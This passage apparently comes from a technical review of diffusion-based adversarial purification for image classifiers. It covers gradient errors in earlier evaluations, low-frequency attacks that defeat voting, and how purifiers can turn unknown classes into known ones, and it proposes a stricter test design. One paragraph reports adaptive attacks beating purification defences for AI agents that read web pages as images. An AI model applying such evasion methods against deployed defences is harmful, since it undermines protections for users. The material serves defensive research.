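In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier program for computing exact gradients through a diffusion purifier. Some ran the denoising network at slightly different diffusion times in the forward and backward passes. Others left out the gradient through "guidance", an extra signal that keeps the purified image close to the input. Most averaged over too few noise draws, while the corrected version can use up to 128 on CIFAR-10. With correct gradients, and with an attack counted as successful if any of several purifications failed, robustness dropped below 17.19%.

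Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack through the purifier changes what the purifier produces, rather than just evading it. The proof does not establish how small a perturbation is enough, so the case against purification depends on the experiments.

They then tried to help the defender by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. In the example above, where 15% of purifications fail, a vote over 11 copies would be wrong only 0.3% of the time. Voting gave partial protection against attacks with a limit on pixel changes, but it works only if most purifications succeed. If the attacker can raise the failure rate to 70%, the vote is wrong 92% of the time.

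Kassis and colleagues achieved this kind of general failure with low-frequency perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels change together. Noise of 0.32 hides a shift of 0.06 in one pixel. But the noise in the average of 100 neighbouring pixels is only 0.03, so the shift survives if all of them share it. The attack reduced robustness to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with voting. The researchers contrast their attack with ones that strictly limit pixel changes, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

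Reported results are better for newer purifiers. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) compared purifiers with adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 under limits on the largest pixel change, the sum of the changes and the Euclidean distance.

| Defence | No attack | Largest change | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
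| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% | 44.30% | 60.80% |
| ADBM | 91.90% | 47.70% | 49.60% | 63.30% |
| DBLP | 94.8% | 58.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% |

Adversarial training still clearly does better against perturbations limited by their largest change, while purifiers do better against the other two kinds. This is the best argument for purification, since a defender rarely knows which kind to expect. But the comparison does not include the low-frequency attack.

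Shortcuts in testing have also persisted. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add more noise where the classifier's attention is strongest. They tested this on 512 images and obtained gradients from a shorter surrogate process, as earlier work had recommended. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that researchers now commonly compute full gradients, because standard AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Full gradients may still be insufficient for testing purifiers that optimise the image during cleaning. According to *TARO* (2026), an attacker has to differentiate through each of those inner steps, including how the purifier's own gradient changes with the input. Many programs leave this out by default, which means the attack is no longer truly white-box.

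One response is to remove the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) searches near the input for an image that a denoising network reconstructs well. It uses fixed noise samples, so the same input always gives the same output. An attacker therefore gains nothing by resubmitting an input, and tests need no averaging. The paper reports large improvements over earlier purifiers against an attacker who knows the fixed noise.

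Simple purifiers are still weak against an attacker who knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, it was 39.6% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be chance.

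### A recent system that joins the two parts

*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) introduced DDAD, which builds detection and denoising on one statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy. A kernel $k$ maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and the discrepancy is the distance between the average points of two groups:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|_{\mathcal H_k}$$

DDAD first tunes its measure of discrepancy to separate clean images from attacked ones as reliably as possible. It then trains a denoiser to reduce that discrepancy while keeping the classifier's labels correct. UNICAD's denoiser aims to restore each image and its features, whereas DDAD's aims to make denoised images, as a group, indistinguishable from clean ones.

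An adaptive attack on DDAD would need a perturbation that keeps the discrepancy low and also survives the denoiser, much as the attack on MagNet used one loss to cover both detectors and reformers. The discrepancy is measured over groups of images, so one attacked image among many clean ones will barely change it. Unknown classes are a separate problem. If foxes are an unknown class, a batch of clean fox images would also differ from clean images of known classes, and the discrepancy alone can't show whether the cause is a new class or an attack.

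### What purification does to an unknown class

The accuracy figures above for diffusion purifiers measure how often images of known classes are labelled correctly, not how often images of unknown classes are rejected. A purifier could score well on them even if it turned every image of an unknown class, such as a fox, into an image of a known one, such as a dog.

The proof that noise makes clean and attacked images more alike holds for any two groups of images, so noise also makes foxes and dogs more alike. Denoising then moves the noisy image towards images that are probable under the generative model. This suggests a real danger that purification could turn a fox into a dog. *NADD* (2026) illustrates a related failure, called purification error, using a model of two clusters of data. Noise is added to an input from one cluster, and denoising moves it into the other.

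An invented example extends this to an unknown class. Suppose the model has learned that every image sits either at −1 ("cat") or at 1 ("dog"), and a fox sits at 0.4, far enough from both for the system to reject it. With $\alpha=0.9$, as before, purification returns a dog to 1 about 99.8% of the time. It moves the fox to 1 about 88% of the time and to −1 otherwise, so the fox always lands exactly on a known class, even without an attack. Real diffusion models are less rigid and may well leave a fox recognisable when the noise is low, but Shao and colleagues' decoder rebuilt an unknown "2" as something like a "9", which suggests that the effect is not purely theoretical.

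Some purifiers have features that could make this worse:

- CMAP, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, introduced, discards the input altogether. It searches for the most similar image that a generator trained on clean data can produce, and classifies that. If the generator can't produce foxes, the classifier never receives one.
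- COUP, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, adds a term to the denoising steps that raises $\log\max_y p(y\mid x)$. This is the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability, which Enevoldsen and colleagues used as an objective for false familiarity attacks. For a system that rejects images with low confidence, COUP would push every unknown image towards acceptance.
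- PurSAMERE lowers the reconstruction error, which Hoang and colleagues find is typically higher for both attacked and out-of-distribution inputs. After cleaning, part of the evidence that an input was unfamiliar may have gone. A limit on how far the image can move restrains this effect.

A gentler purifier avoids these problems but protects less. If an attacker has perturbed an image of a fox so that it is classified as a dog, light JPEG compression may preserve both the fox and the perturbation, and the system will then accept the image as a dog.

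Changing the order of the steps doesn't resolve the conflict. A system that rejects before purifying will reject a cat that a false novelty attack has disguised, while one that decides only after purifying may accept a fox that the purifier has changed. A purifier trained on a very broad collection of images might remove noise while preserving foxes, since it would assign them high probability, but this approach would have the same weakness as training on outliers.

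### The test that is missing

A convincing test of detect-and-purify would include clean and attacked images of both kinds, and would attack each in the direction that causes harm.

| Image | Attacker's aim | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | None | Right label |
| Unknown class | None | Rejection |
| Known class | Rejection | Right label |
| Known class | A different known label | Right label |
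| Unknown class | Any known label | Rejection |

UNICAD's tests did not include the last row. The second row is also necessary, both with and without the purifier, to show whether the purifier alone makes unknown images look familiar.

The attacker's loss has to match the system's decision rule. UNICAD accepts an image if its similarity to a known class reaches the threshold either before or after denoising. With $S$ for the highest similarity to any class and $P$ for the purifier, the quantity to attack is

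$$A(x)=\max\big\{S(x),\;S(P(x))\big\}$$

A false familiarity attack has to raise $A$ above the threshold $\theta$, and can do so by fooling whichever check is easier. A false novelty attack has to bring both similarities below $\theta$ with a single perturbation. A system like MagNet accepts an image only if it passes every check, so the maximum becomes a minimum over the margins by which it passes. False novelty is then the easier attack, because the image has to fail only one check. In both cases the attacker has to compute gradients through the detector and every step of the purifier. The attacker should also try each known class as a separate target and keep the best result.

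The tester should choose $\theta$ on clean images of known classes, with the whole system running, and keep it fixed during every attack. If the purifier is random, the results should include the average over many purifications and the share of images that get through at least once in a stated number of attempts. The test should include low-frequency perturbations as well as perturbations within the usual limits on pixel changes.

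The purifier's training data also need checking, because they may include the classes withheld from the classifier. Pei and colleagues, for example, used a ready-made diffusion model for CIFAR-10. If a researcher withholds trucks from the classifier but uses a diffusion model trained on the full dataset, the purifier has already learned what trucks look like and will probably preserve them. The researcher would have to retrain the diffusion model without trucks to find out what the purifier does to a class that is new to the whole system.
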